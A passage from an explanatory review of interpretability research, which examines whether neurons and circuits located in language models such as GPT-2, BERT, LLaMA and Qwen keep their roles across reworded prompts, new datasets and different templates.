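| Chen and colleagues' combined score | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Breadth | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Peak | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Neuron B is the kind of neuron that a search with only the first wording would rank highest.

The combined score changed the erasure results considerably. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, the effect of erasing the neurons it selected carried over to other wordings at 0.30, the same as for consistent facts with the ordinary search. Unrelated answers changed 12% of the time, and perplexity rose by only 9%. Many inconsistent facts therefore have neurons that matter for several wordings, but a search based on one wording ranks them too low. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that neurons belong to the query. The results better fit a weaker version of that claim, in which each wording has its own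 strongest neurons but also shares some with other wordings.

Pooling selects neurons for being consistent across a fact's wordings. Chen and colleagues used all of those wordings to calculate the score, so they had none left to test it on.

*One Mind, Many Tongues* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which has largely the same authors, used a similar score and also pooled seven languages. Using only one query per language kept 83% to 87% of the effect of suppressing or amplifying the neurons. This result may understate how much the extra wordings matter, because even the reduced version combined seven languages.

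Their erasure experiment also shows why a random baseline is necessary. On LLaMA3-8b, the pooled neurons scored 61.5 out of 100 for carrying over to other wordings, but the same number of random neurons scored 35.8. Chen and colleagues report 0.30 without such a baseline. That figure comes from a different dataset, so it can't be compared directly with these scores.

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) trained a mask for each fact and question format (such as filling a blank or multiple choice). Each mask selects a small set of neurons and attention heads. Removing that set had to destroy the answer, and its activations had to be able to restore the answer when the prompt no longer named the subject. They trained each mask on five wordings and tested it on two new ones.

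When OLMo-2-7B was asked about countries' official languages, removing the selected parts of the model cut accuracy on new wordings by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy fell by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format. A fact can therefore depend on the same parts of the model after the question is reworded, as long as the format stays the same.

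The separation between formats is less certain because the training penalised masks that affected other formats. The result shows that format-specific parts exist, but it does not show how much the formats also share.

Elhelo and colleagues also have evidence that does not involve locating neurons, so noise in a neuron search cannot explain it. They followed OLMo-3-7B through training and looked at facts it could already recall in one format. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, it still could not recall the fact in a second format when it had become competent at that format.

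### Why the determiner neurons look more stable

Neuron 1094 appeared for every plural word pair across 1,000 sentence frames, while most facts in LLaMA3-8b seem to involve different neurons with every rewording. The two tests changed different parts of the prompt. Niu and colleagues kept the determiner and noun and replaced the words around them. A paraphrase keeps the subject and the answer but replaces the words that link them, such as "premiered on" with "originally aired on".

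Neurons for a fact's subject might be more likely than neurons for its relation to stay the same when the question is rephrased. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for neurons tied to one entity by varying what the prompts asked about it. In many cases a few neurons were enough to make a model respond as if the prompt were about that entity.

The numbers are not comparable either. Niu and colleagues pooled 1,000 sentences for each word pair and reported the neurons that most of the sentences shared, whereas Chen and colleagues searched each prompt separately and counted every neuron they found. If neuron 1094 appeared in all 1,000 sentences for "those horses", and every tenth sentence added one neuron found nowhere else, the consistency score would be 1/101, or about 0.01. The behaviour would be classed as inconsistent even though neuron 1094 appeared in every sentence.

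For a fair comparison, a researcher could keep "The capital of Canada is ___" and vary only the text before it, as in "Carl told his neighbour that the capital of Canada is ___". The fact neurons might then be as stable as those for determiners. The grammatical counterpart of a paraphrase is a change of construction. BERT's listed number neurons changed completely under such a change, when the blank moved from the determiner to the noun.

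## Testing a neuron on natural text and new datasets

In the earlier tests, people or programs wrote each prompt to target one behaviour. Ordinary text isn't written that way, so it can show whether a neuron also responds to other things. One of the clearest early tests on ordinary text began in 2023, when two researchers studied how GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model, selects "a" or "an". The right article depends on the first sound of the next word, which the model has not yet produced.

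### From one prompt to ten million tokens

The researchers first needed a prompt for which "an" was the most likely next word, and they had trouble finding one. They chose a prompt that mentions picking a pear from a pear tree, then continues "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64%. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", the model predicted "a" instead.

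They then used activation patching to find out which parts of the model made the difference. They ran the lemon prompt repeatedly, each time replacing one activation with its value from the apple prompt, and measured how far the prediction moved back towards "an". If D is the logit of "an" (its score before the conversion to a probability) minus the logit of "a", then:

recovery = (D after patching − D for lemon) / (D for apple − D for lemon)

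For example, if D is 1 for the apple prompt and −1 for the lemon prompt, a patch that brings it to 0 has a recovery of 50%. Patching only neuron 892 in layer 31 recovered 50%. Patching the whole MLP block in that layer recovered 49%, so the block's other neurons contributed nothing on balance.

This result comes from one pair of prompts. To see whether it held more widely, the researchers ran GPT-2 Large on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a collection that includes books, code and academic writing. The more active neuron 892 was, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was.

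The test shows what GPT-2 predicts when the neuron is very active, but not how often it predicts "an" without relying on the neuron. The researchers recorded the neuron's activations on this text without changing them, so the causal evidence still comes from the apple and lemon prompts. GPT-2 predicted "an" about 1,500 times in the sample, though the word occurred 12,000 times. Suppressing the neuron at the 1,500 places where GPT-2 predicted "an" would show how much the model depends on it in ordinary text.

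### What the output weights add

A neuron's writing weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on any dataset. Neuron 892's weights had a far higher product with the output vector for "an" than with those for words like "any" and "had", and no other neuron had as high a product with "an". The neuron therefore pushes the model towards "an" whenever it is active, although the four layers after it could cancel the effect.

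The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, using the weights to find neurons and then checking them on the 10 million tokens. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 stood out for its high product with "though". But its activation was a much less reliable guide to when the model would predict "though", because the neuron also promotes "however". The analysis counted a failure whenever the neuron was active and GPT-2 predicted "however".

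When a neuron seems to fail on new text, it may be behaving consistently under a label that is too narrow, so a better description might be enough to fix the problem.

The results were cleaner when the researchers required the neuron and the word to be each other's best match. The five highest-scoring pairs all showed a strong relationship between activation and prediction.

### A unit that seems to change its meaning

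Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, describe a much less encouraging case. They ran BERT-base on 624,712 sentences from four collections and looked at the sentences with the highest activations for a given unit. For unit 221 in the last layer, the top sentences had a clear theme in each collection, but the theme kept changing:

| Collection | Top sentences for unit 221 |
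|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | Events, with the date at the start of the sentence |
| Novels | Someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

With only the Quora questions, it would be natural to conclude that the unit detects song titles.

Other units had the same problem. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single units and 14% of the random sets. However, the units averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

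Top examples mislead partly because they are so few. Ten of the 164,246 Quora questions make up 0.006% of the collection and show nothing about the unit's more typical activations.

The patterns can arise because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. If one question about a song has an extreme value on some unit, other questions about songs probably will too. The four collections also occupy different regions of the vector space, and a simple classifier could easily tell most of them apart. The most extreme Quora questions are therefore unlikely to resemble the most extreme sentences from novels, even though the unit measures the same quantity in both.

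Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, which combine all 768 units in arbitrary proportions. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for these directions. A recognisable pattern in a unit's top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the unit has a function of its own. Some of the patterns may not have been real, since one annotator found an average of 0.56 per set and another found 1.6.

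Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a test that used the whole range of activations, and its results were more mixed. They sorted the sentences in each collection into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more common or steadily less common from one group to the next. This was true of 23% to 30% of the combinations of unit and word within a single collection, but only 1.9% in all four. By chance, it would happen 1.7% of the time in one collection and almost never in all four. Some units therefore have a consistent relationship with particular words, but looking at the top ten sentences is a bad way to find them.

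It is unclear how far this result applies to MLP neurons. Unit 221 is an entry in BERT's final residual stream, measured at a marker before each sentence, so it is unsurprising that random directions looked just as meaningful.

### Are neurons tied to one word safer?

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* that their work may avoid the illusion. They studied "next-token neurons", which, like neuron 892, have writing weights that closely match one word's output vector. Such a neuron should promote the same word in any context. They also used prompts from the Pile, and each of the 50 sets of top prompts they checked included text from at least two of its component datasets, usually three to five.

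This is a reasonable defence of claims about what a neuron promotes, but it doesn't establish what activates the neuron. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the strongest activations, and that a neuron could reach that level in only one type of text.

They found that neuron 364 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large promotes "number". One attention head activates it in rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another in phrases such as "passport number". Tests on music news and on official forms might both confirm that this is a "number" neuron, even though different attention heads activate it.

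*NeuronScope* (2026) describes each neuron with a set of concepts, based on text that strongly activates it in both chatbot conversations and web pages. This makes it less likely that the theme of one collection will be mistaken for the neuron's whole function. But the paper pools the two sources, so it does not test whether a description based on conversations also works for web pages.

### Neurons for people and places

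*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* provides newer evidence that a single neuron can matter outside the prompts used to find it. The researchers looked for "entity cells", neurons tied to one person, place or other entity, using phrases like "The role of Donald Trump". They measured each neuron at the last token of the name, rescaled its activation by comparison with 399 unrelated prompts, and ranked the neurons by:

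score = mean² / standard deviation

The score is higher for neurons that are strongly and consistently active. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron for 99% of the 200 entities was in the first six layers.

The researchers tested these neurons by multiplying their activations by negative numbers, a stronger intervention than setting them to zero. When they did this to the Obama neuron, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. In an automated version of this test, 131 of the 200 neurons had a substantial effect specific to their entity.

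The researchers then took questions from PopQA, a dataset of questions about entities, and replaced each entity's name with "X". They gave X an average entity vector and set the entity's neuron to the activation it would have for the real name. They tested 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name. The right answer was among the model's top five next tokens for 63.3% of these questions, compared with 1.8% both with the average vector alone and with another entity's neuron.

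Full questions are quite different from phrases like "The role of Donald Trump", so this is good evidence that the effect carries over to new prompts. But the 63.3% figure may be too high, because the researchers chose the best of nine intervention strengths for each entity.

They also repeated the search with different versions of a name. Most misspellings and alternative forms of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, 10941 in layer 2. The same happened with variants of "FBI" and with the name of Paris in different languages. These examples are encouraging, but they cover only three entities and do not show how often the other neurons would give similarly consistent results.

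In the full list of neurons, the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. Because the search measured activations at the end of the name, these neurons may respond to the word "Madrid" or "Troy" regardless of what the full name refers to. A neuron that still responds when a name is misspelled can also respond to different entities with similar names.

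The researchers also report using only two prompts per entity. This is another weakness, because a neuron can get a high score just because its two activations happen to be almost equal. A neuron with activations of 10 and 12 gets a score of 121, while a far less active neuron with activations of 2.00 and 2.02 gets 404. This may be why some of the 69 other neurons failed the suppression test.

The results also depend on the model. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had nearly the same entity cells as the base model, but the evidence was weaker in the other model families.

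### Different neurons for the same signal

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the claim that a few neurons can indicate when a model is giving a false answer. It shows that when a search on a new dataset returns different neurons, the original finding has not necessarily failed.

The researchers had Gemma 3 4B answer each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups using the contributions of 348,160 neurons. The training penalised using many neurons, so the classifier kept only a handful, and these were the "hallucination neurons". The researchers did this separately for general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions people had asked on the web (NQ-Open).

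No neuron was on all three lists. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet every classifier worked better than chance on the other two datasets. The table gives the probability that a classifier ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where guessing would give 0.50:

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
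|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| BioASQ | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| NQ-Open | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The likely explanation is that many neurons carry similar information. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier left out. If two neurons are almost interchangeable, the penalty makes the classifier keep one of them, and small differences in the data can determine which.

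Cavus and colleagues measured this instability by resampling the questions within each dataset and repeating the search. The average Jaccard index between the resulting lists was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open. Even lists from the same dataset therefore overlap only partly, and the index of 0.29 between TriviaQA and BioASQ is around half the index within a single dataset.

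The BioASQ classifier ranked answers from the other datasets better than chance, but at its normal cut-off it classified them no better than guessing.

There is also little evidence that these neurons cause false answers. Suppressing them reduced Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, but suppressing random neurons in the same layers reduced it to 48.2%. The significance test compares suppression with no suppression, so it does not show that the selected neurons matter more than random ones. And if these neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should have made the model more accurate. The lists may include neurons that indicate correct answers as well as ones that indicate false answers.

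### Stable neurons without a specific function

Conversely, a search can return the same neurons every time even though they have no particular connection to the behaviour of interest. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for "critical neurons", which a model needs to produce language at all. They added random noise to a text's input vectors 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. Starting with the highest-ranked neuron, they then set one more to zero at a time until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

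In one model with 70 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the search returned three neurons for each of 16 texts. The texts included encyclopedia entries, news, biographies and descriptions of films and television, in English, French, German, Chinese and Spanish. Qin and colleagues state that the three neurons were the same each time, although their table for these texts gives only the number found. (Most of the critical neurons are in the last step of an MLP block, which writes to the residual stream, so "units" may be a more accurate name.)

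Setting all three neurons to zero raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 8 to 22,000 and reduced its scores to zero on seven benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. Anyone who tested these neurons only on grammatical agreement would find a huge effect in every sentence frame and dataset, and could easily mistake them for grammar neurons. Few findings about neurons look this stable across texts, but testing unrelated abilities as well would reveal the mistake.

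Suppressing one neuron at a time could lead to the opposite error. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has four critical neurons, perplexity on the same kind of text was 17.9 before any suppression. Suppressing any one of the four raised it to at most 18.5, suppressing any three to at most 24.9, and suppressing all four to about 1.6 million.

### Scoring a description on text it has not seen

Many interpretability projects describe a neuron in words, such as "days of the week". To test whether the description generalises, researchers can use it to predict the neuron's activations on new text.

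In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score each description, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on ten pieces of text, then correlated the predictions with the real activations. Five of the texts contained some of the neuron's highest activations, and the other five were random.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They generated new sentences that fit each description and searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron. On average, only 64% of the examples that fit a description activated the neuron (precision), and only 50% of the examples that activated the neuron fit the description (recall). For example, a neuron described as "reflexive pronouns"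 was active for "themselves" in one sentence but not for "herself" in another.

The original scores were too high because of how the ten texts were chosen. Suppose a neuron is described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001" but responds only to "2000". The five top texts all contain "2000", so they fit the description. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is only a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts will expose the error.

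Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined this problem more generally. They give the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Description | Precision | Recall | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

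Precision alone can't distinguish the description "pet" from descriptions that are too narrow. Looking only at a neuron's top examples amounts to measuring recall, which on its own can't distinguish "pet" from a description that is too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks for any method that scores neuron descriptions. Both start with a correct description and labels marking the inputs that fit it. The first check removes half of these labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The second doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, as if the description were too broad. A sound method should give a lower score in both cases.

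Only five of the 18 methods clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the Jaccard index, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and a measure based on the precision-recall curve. Correlation passed only with an ordinary random sample. Extra labels lowered its score for 99.9% of neurons on such a sample, but for only 60% when half the sample consisted of top activations, as in OpenAI's method.

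Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend evaluating a description on data that wasn't used to write it. For BERT's unit 221, the new data should also come from a different collection, because a description based on some Quora questions might work well on other Quora questions but fail on novels.

Even an accurate description only predicts when a neuron is active, not whether the model uses the neuron. Huang and colleagues tested this by swapping activations between prompts such as "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is", then checking whether the answer changed to match. Neurons chosen by their descriptions mostly did no better than random ones, and the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough to change the answer. This is consistent with the result for neuron 892, because Huang and colleagues required the answer to change completely, whereas patching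 neuron 892 restored only half of the difference between the logits of "an" and "a".

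## Why the located parts change with the template

When a search finds different parts of a model for different templates, there are four likely explanations, and more than one can be true.

| Explanation | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The search is noisy | Repeat the search with the same template and new prompts | The parts change about as much as they do between templates |
| The model does the task in different ways | Use the parts found with one template on another | They work less well there |
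| Several parts can do the same job | Use the parts found with one template on another | They work equally well, although the second search did not return them |
| The model uses the same part in different ways | Compare what the part receives with each template | The part stays, but its inputs change |

Most of the evidence concerns circuits, not single neurons. The parts of these circuits are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and researchers mainly compare the connections between them, called edges. The results apply only partly to neurons. An edge can change while a neuron keeps the same function, if the same information reaches the neuron by another route. An MLP block can also stay in the circuit while the neurons inside it that contribute to the result change.

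### Noise in the scores

A typical circuit search scores every edge on each prompt, averages the scores over many prompts, and keeps the highest-scoring edges. The scores often come from integrated gradients, but the calculation differs from the one for neurons. The software changes one prompt into another in small steps, for example from a plural subject to a singular one, and measures the gradient with respect to the edge's activation at each step. The score is the average gradient multiplied by the total change in the activation.

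Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show that this can put edges in the wrong order. An activation may change a lot in one step and very little in the next, but the average gives every step the same weight. They recommend conductance, which multiplies each gradient by the change in that step:

integrated gradients = total change × average gradient

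conductance = sum of (change × gradient) over all steps

Here is their counterexample, rescaled to whole numbers:

| Step | Edge A: change | Edge A: gradient | Edge B: change | Edge B: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Edge A really contributes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and edge B contributes 3. Integrated gradients gives A a score of 5 × 2/3 ≈ 3.3 and B a score of 3 × 1 = 3, so it wrongly ranks A above B. Conductance gives the correct values, 2 and 3.

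Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same source and used each set to search for circuits with both conductance and integrated gradients. The circuits found with conductance overlapped across sets at least as much as those found with integrated gradients, and often more, but they were not consistently better at reproducing the model's behaviour.

The flaw does not affect the scores of BERT's number neurons. The search for those neurons raises the neuron's own activation in equal steps, so equal weights are correct. The problem arises only when the software changes the prompt and the activation changes in unequal steps as a result.

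Scores would vary between prompts even if they were measured without error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effects of edges in GPT-2 small exactly, by replacing one edge's activation at a time. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half of its mean. When they used a fast gradient approximation instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The approximation therefore adds a lot of noise, but the same edge also matters more for some prompts than for others.

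Méloux and colleagues also compared whole circuits after resampling the original prompts with repeats allowed, generating new prompts, or paraphrasing the originals. The average Jaccard indices were 0.56, 0.79 and 0.80, respectively. The last average leaves out subject-verb agreement, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for that task. For the five combinations of model and task with all three results, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. In these tests, paraphrasing changed the circuit no more than generating new prompts did.

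The low figure for resampling is odd because reusing old prompts should not change a circuit more than generating new ones. The setups probably differed in other ways. For one task in Llama-3.2-1B, circuits from resampled data gave a different answer from the full model 66% of the time, compared with 15% for circuits from new data.

The choice of analysis settings can matter as much as the choice of prompts. When Méloux and colleagues changed how they scored and averaged edges in an instruction-tuned Llama model, some circuits for a task about years had an overlap of less than 0.1 with the most typical circuit. The circuits for subject-verb agreement were more stable, with overlaps of 0.53 to 0.96.

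### A yardstick for overlap

Suppose two templates give circuits of 100 edges each, and the circuits share 75 edges. Their Jaccard index is 75/125, or 0.60. That number alone is not enough to tell whether changing the template made any difference, because two searches with the same template might also give circuits that share only 75 edges.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) make that comparison for circuits. They studied models that rate text from 1 to 5 on qualities such as grammar. To measure ordinary variation, they compared the circuits from two halves of the data, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did for units.

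They then changed the prompts in two ways. The milder version reworded only the instruction, from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". The stronger version also renamed the labels in the prompt, such as "Sentence:" to "Input:". The table shows the overlap between the top 100 edges, in percent:

| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Reworded instruction | Renamed labels as well |
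|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 76 | 68 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity of two sentences | 75 | 60 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whether one sentence implies another | 62 | 74 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 35 | 56 | 34 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity of two sentences | 77 | 59 | 46 |
| Gemma-3-12B, whether one sentence implies another | 65 | 54 | 43 |
| Average | 65 | 62 | 42 |

On average, rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as using the other half of the data, so an overlap of 62% is not by itself evidence that the circuit depends on the wording. Random sets of edges overlapped by less than 7%.

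The comparison may understate how much rewording changes the circuits. The two halves contain different texts, and each search uses only half the data. The reworded prompts appear to use the same texts as the originals, which should make their circuits more alike. A fairer test would compare one half in the old wording with the other half in the new wording.

Renaming the labels had a clearer effect, even though "Sentence:" and "Input:" mean nearly the same thing here. The amount a prompt's meaning changes therefore poorly predicts how much its circuit will change.

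Changing the scoring method can affect which parts are located more than rewording the prompt does. When Feldhus and colleagues kept the prompts the same but calculated the gradients by a different rule, the two sets of top 200 edges overlapped by 42% on average, compared with 54% to 75% between the original and reworded prompts for circuits of that size. If two studies that use different templates find different neurons, the cause may therefore be their methods rather than their templates.

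### When the model does the task differently

Wu and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for a separate subject-verb agreement circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, which covered 15 sentence types. The circuits fell into two groups, a pattern that noise cannot explain. They overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

Wu and colleagues present this as an effect of rephrasing, but their templates are not paraphrases of each other. They differ in which noun controls the verb:

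| Beginning of the sentence | Noun that controls the next verb |
|---|---|
| "The book from the shelves" | "book", the first noun |
| "The teachers the parent" (as in "The teachers the parent likes") | "parent", the last word |

Attention must move the controlling noun's number to another position before the model can predict the verb, unless the noun comes last. This difference may be what separates the two groups, and Finlayson and colleagues reported a similar division in GPT-2. It would also explain why Wu and colleagues found a sharp split while studies of genuine paraphrases found only modest changes.

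Wu and colleagues also tested whether a circuit from one prompt works on another, using one sentence of each kind. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its value for a sentence with the opposite grammatical number, and measured the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
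| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The paper concludes from a negative number that the transferred circuit pushed the second prompt towards the wrong verb. But a circuit that did nothing would probably also give a negative number, because everything outside it comes from a sentence that calls for the wrong form. The safer conclusion is that this circuit did not transfer, while the other one transferred fairly well. The test also covers only one pair of prompts.

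Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested transfer on a larger scale. For each of four tasks, they wrote variants that differed in grammar, difficulty or subject matter. One task was to recall what is in a box, as in "The coin is in box A, the pen is in box B. Box A contains the". Another was to name a recipient, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave the ball to". For each pair of variants, they tested whether the circuit from one reproduced the model's behaviour on the other.

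| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling what is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Naming the recipient | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits worked on both variants in only 43 of the 136 pairs, but completely separate mechanisms also seem to be rare. In most pairs, one circuit worked on both variants and the other did not. The first circuit may contain everything the second variant needs, or the two circuits may share only some of their important edges.

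The totals mostly reflect the box task, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. The test also counts any loss larger than the expected noise as a failure, even if most of the effect remains. Rai and colleagues estimated that noise by resampling the test prompts, which leaves out the variation from searching on different prompts. Some of the one-way results may therefore be due to which prompts the search happened to use.

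In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list reproduced 93% of the model's preference for the right answer, but only 27% on prompts about the eighth item. The overlap between circuits fell as the positions moved further apart. It was between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth. A model may therefore shift gradually from one mechanism to the next.

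A search that pools prompts can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with prompts about boxes and searched for one circuit. The circuit they found reproduced 92% of the model's preference on addition and 70% on boxes, although neither task's own circuit worked on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the box circuit. So a circuit can perform well on every template in a dataset by containing a separate mechanism for each.

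The search for BERT's number neurons is less prone to this problem because it counts how many sentences a neuron passes in. A few extreme sentences can raise an average, but a neuron with a high count must matter in many sentences. Still, the sharing threshold is 62%, so up to 38% of sentences could rely on different neurons.

Wu and colleagues hoped that sparse training, which forces most of a model's weights to zero, would make the model reuse one circuit across templates. They tested small models trained on computer code. When the task was to close a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model of similar quality. In a task about the Python keywords "else" and "elif", it was 0.39 in both.

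Among the sparse models, those with fewer non-zero weights had more overlap between templates, but also more overlap between the two unrelated tasks. These models may simply have had fewer parts available, so each part had to serve more purposes.

### The same part with different inputs

A part can stay in the circuit while the information it uses changes. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* by tracing signals. A signal is what an earlier part writes along a particular direction, and an attention head uses it to decide which word to attend to. The researchers identified the signals that matter by removing the most influential ones until the head no longer attended strongly to that word.

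One study used the task of naming the recipient, with 15 wordings and two orders of names. In "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave the ball to", the recipient, Anna, is named first, and the other order begins "Tom and Anna". GPT-2 small's circuits formed two groups according to the order of the names, and the wording made no clear difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed more and smaller groups, which followed the wording.

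In GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9 copies the recipient's name to the output with both orders. But the signals that tell it where to attend differ sharply. When the recipient comes second, several earlier heads mark that name as the second item in a pair. That cue is useless when the recipient comes first, so the head relies on more general signs of repetition and parallel structure. A search that lists only heads would conclude that nothing had changed. (Another language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so their exact meaning is less certain than the difference between them.)

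Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern in the multilingual model mGPT. It used many of the same parts for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals were specific to one language.

The same could be true of neurons, although this method does not trace what makes an MLP block produce a signal. Neuron 1094 might receive the signal for a plural noun from one attention head when the noun directly follows the blank, and from another when an adjective comes between them. The neuron would then pass every test of location, but its function would depend on a different head in each template. If no head supplied that signal in a third template, the neuron would not respond there.

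### Parts that can replace each other

If several parts can do the same job, a search may return one of them for the first template and another for the second. Cavus and colleagues found something like this for single neurons, since most of the neurons they selected had close substitutes. In such cases, collecting more prompts does not necessarily lead to one correct answer. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this problem, known as non-identifiability, from instability caused by too little data.

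The transfer tests provide some evidence of redundancy in circuits. Rai and colleagues report a median overlap of 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. Circuits can therefore perform the same task even when many of their edges differ, although some of the unshared edges may have little effect. Because the two medians are so close, the amount of overlap is also a poor guide to whether a circuit will transfer.

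Feldhus and colleagues suggest that the larger Gemma-3-27B had less consistent circuits than the 12B version because of redundancy. On the sentence-similarity task, circuits found on two halves of the data shared 59% of their edges in the larger model, compared with 77% in the smaller one. The larger model's two circuits still shared about two-thirds of the parts that the edges connect. This fits a model with several equivalent routes between the same parts, but it would also fit a model with many edges of nearly equal importance, whose ranking changes with small differences in the data.

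A more direct test is to remove one part and see whether others compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer increased another's effect on the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar but only partial compensation when individual attention heads are removed on ordinary text.

A model can compensate for a weakened part without a spare part taking over. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four models decide whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. Some later neurons pushed in the opposite direction even before the researchers intervened. When the main neurons' signal weakened, this opposition weakened too, so the model's preference changed less than expected.

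Ahmad and colleagues call these later neurons counterweights. A counterweight does not perform the main neuron's function, so its response is not evidence that the model has two interchangeable truth neurons. When a researcher suppresses a number neuron, the same effect could make that neuron look less important than it is.

Their work also shows why suppression can have different effects on different prompts even if a neuron's role stays the same. They compare each statement with a false or true counterpart and put the neuron's activation on a scale. A value of 1 is its normal activation, 0 is halfway between the two statements, and −1 is its activation for the counterpart. The table uses invented activations to show where suppression falls on this scale:

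| Normal activation | Activation for the counterpart | Suppression on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | −3 |

The original activation is 4 in all three rows. In the first row, suppression only removes the difference between the two statements. In the second, it has the same effect on the neuron as switching to the counterpart. In the third, it pushes the activation far beyond any value either statement would produce.

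The same would apply to neuron 1094, with singular and plural versions of a sentence in place of true and false statements. If its activation before singular nouns is close to zero in one template but well above zero in another, suppressing the neuron is a more extreme intervention in the second. A difference between the results would then not show that the neuron has a different function in each template. Replacing its plural activation with the one from the matching singular sentence would avoid this problem. But Ahmad and colleagues identified the main neurons only for verdicts on true and false statements, so their results do not show that the same neurons matter in other tasks.

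### Single templates or whole tasks

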